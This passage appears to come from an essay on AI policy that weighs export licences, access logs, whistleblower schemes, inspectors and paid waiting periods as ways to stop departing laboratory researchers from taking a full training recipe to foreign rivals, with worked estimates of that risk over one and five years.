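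In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company he thinks is winning the race. The November plan partly answers this objection by calling for binding law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Amodei presents it as a small first step and considers a full halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That fear is reasonable only if democracies could not verify a halt, so the disagreement depends heavily on how well inspectors and informants would work.

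### Five departures a year

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom know a complete training recipe. If 10 per cent of the researchers leave each year, and those 50 leave at the same rate as the rest, the laboratory loses five people a year who know the whole recipe and 95 who know part of it or none.

| Instrument | What it would notice | What it would not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Licences by nationality | Any of the five who needed a licence to learn the recipe | Citizens and permanent residents among them |
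| Security duties and access logs | That all five had read the recipe, and whether they copied it | What they remember |
| Whistleblower schemes | A plan to sell the recipe, if a colleague hears of it | Advice given at the new employer |
| Review before publication | A paper that reveals part of the recipe | All five, if they publish nothing |
| Inspectors and interviews | That all five are leaving, and where they say they are going | A false answer or a secret employer |

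If the United States put recipes on its control list and ten of the 50 people needed a deemed-export licence, officials would have a file on one of the five people who leave in an average year, while an access log would cover all five. None of these measures would reveal the advice that an engineer who seemed honest gave to a new employer abroad, unless someone there reported it.

The risk builds up over time. The table below gives the chance that at least one person joins a foreign rival with the complete recipe, assuming that the leavers decide independently:

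| Share of leavers who join a foreign rival | Within one year (5 leavers) | Within five years (25 leavers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 41 per cent | 93 per cent |

The laboratory could reduce this risk most directly by letting fewer people learn the whole recipe. If only ten people knew it, five years of departures would carry the same risk as one year does now. A rival could still hire several people who each knew a part, but it would have to find the right ones and persuade them all to move.

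A laboratory could also pay departing staff to wait before joining a competitor, as Google DeepMind has reportedly done with some British staff. Keeping five people on full salary for a year would add about half a per cent to the payroll if they earned the average. They are likely to be senior, so the increase would perhaps be several times that. A laboratory in California would probably need a change in the law or the employee's continuing consent to do this.

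Under a research agreement, the same proportions would mean 25 such departures a year among MIRI's 5,000 researchers. Inspectors could easily interview that many people and check a few months later that each was doing the job they had described. If one had disappeared, it would be worth asking why. But the interviews would miss researchers who stayed and continued the banned work for their own government. To catch them, inspectors would need an informant or evidence from the chips the researchers used. This makes limits on computing power attractive, because they don't depend on tracking knowledge.
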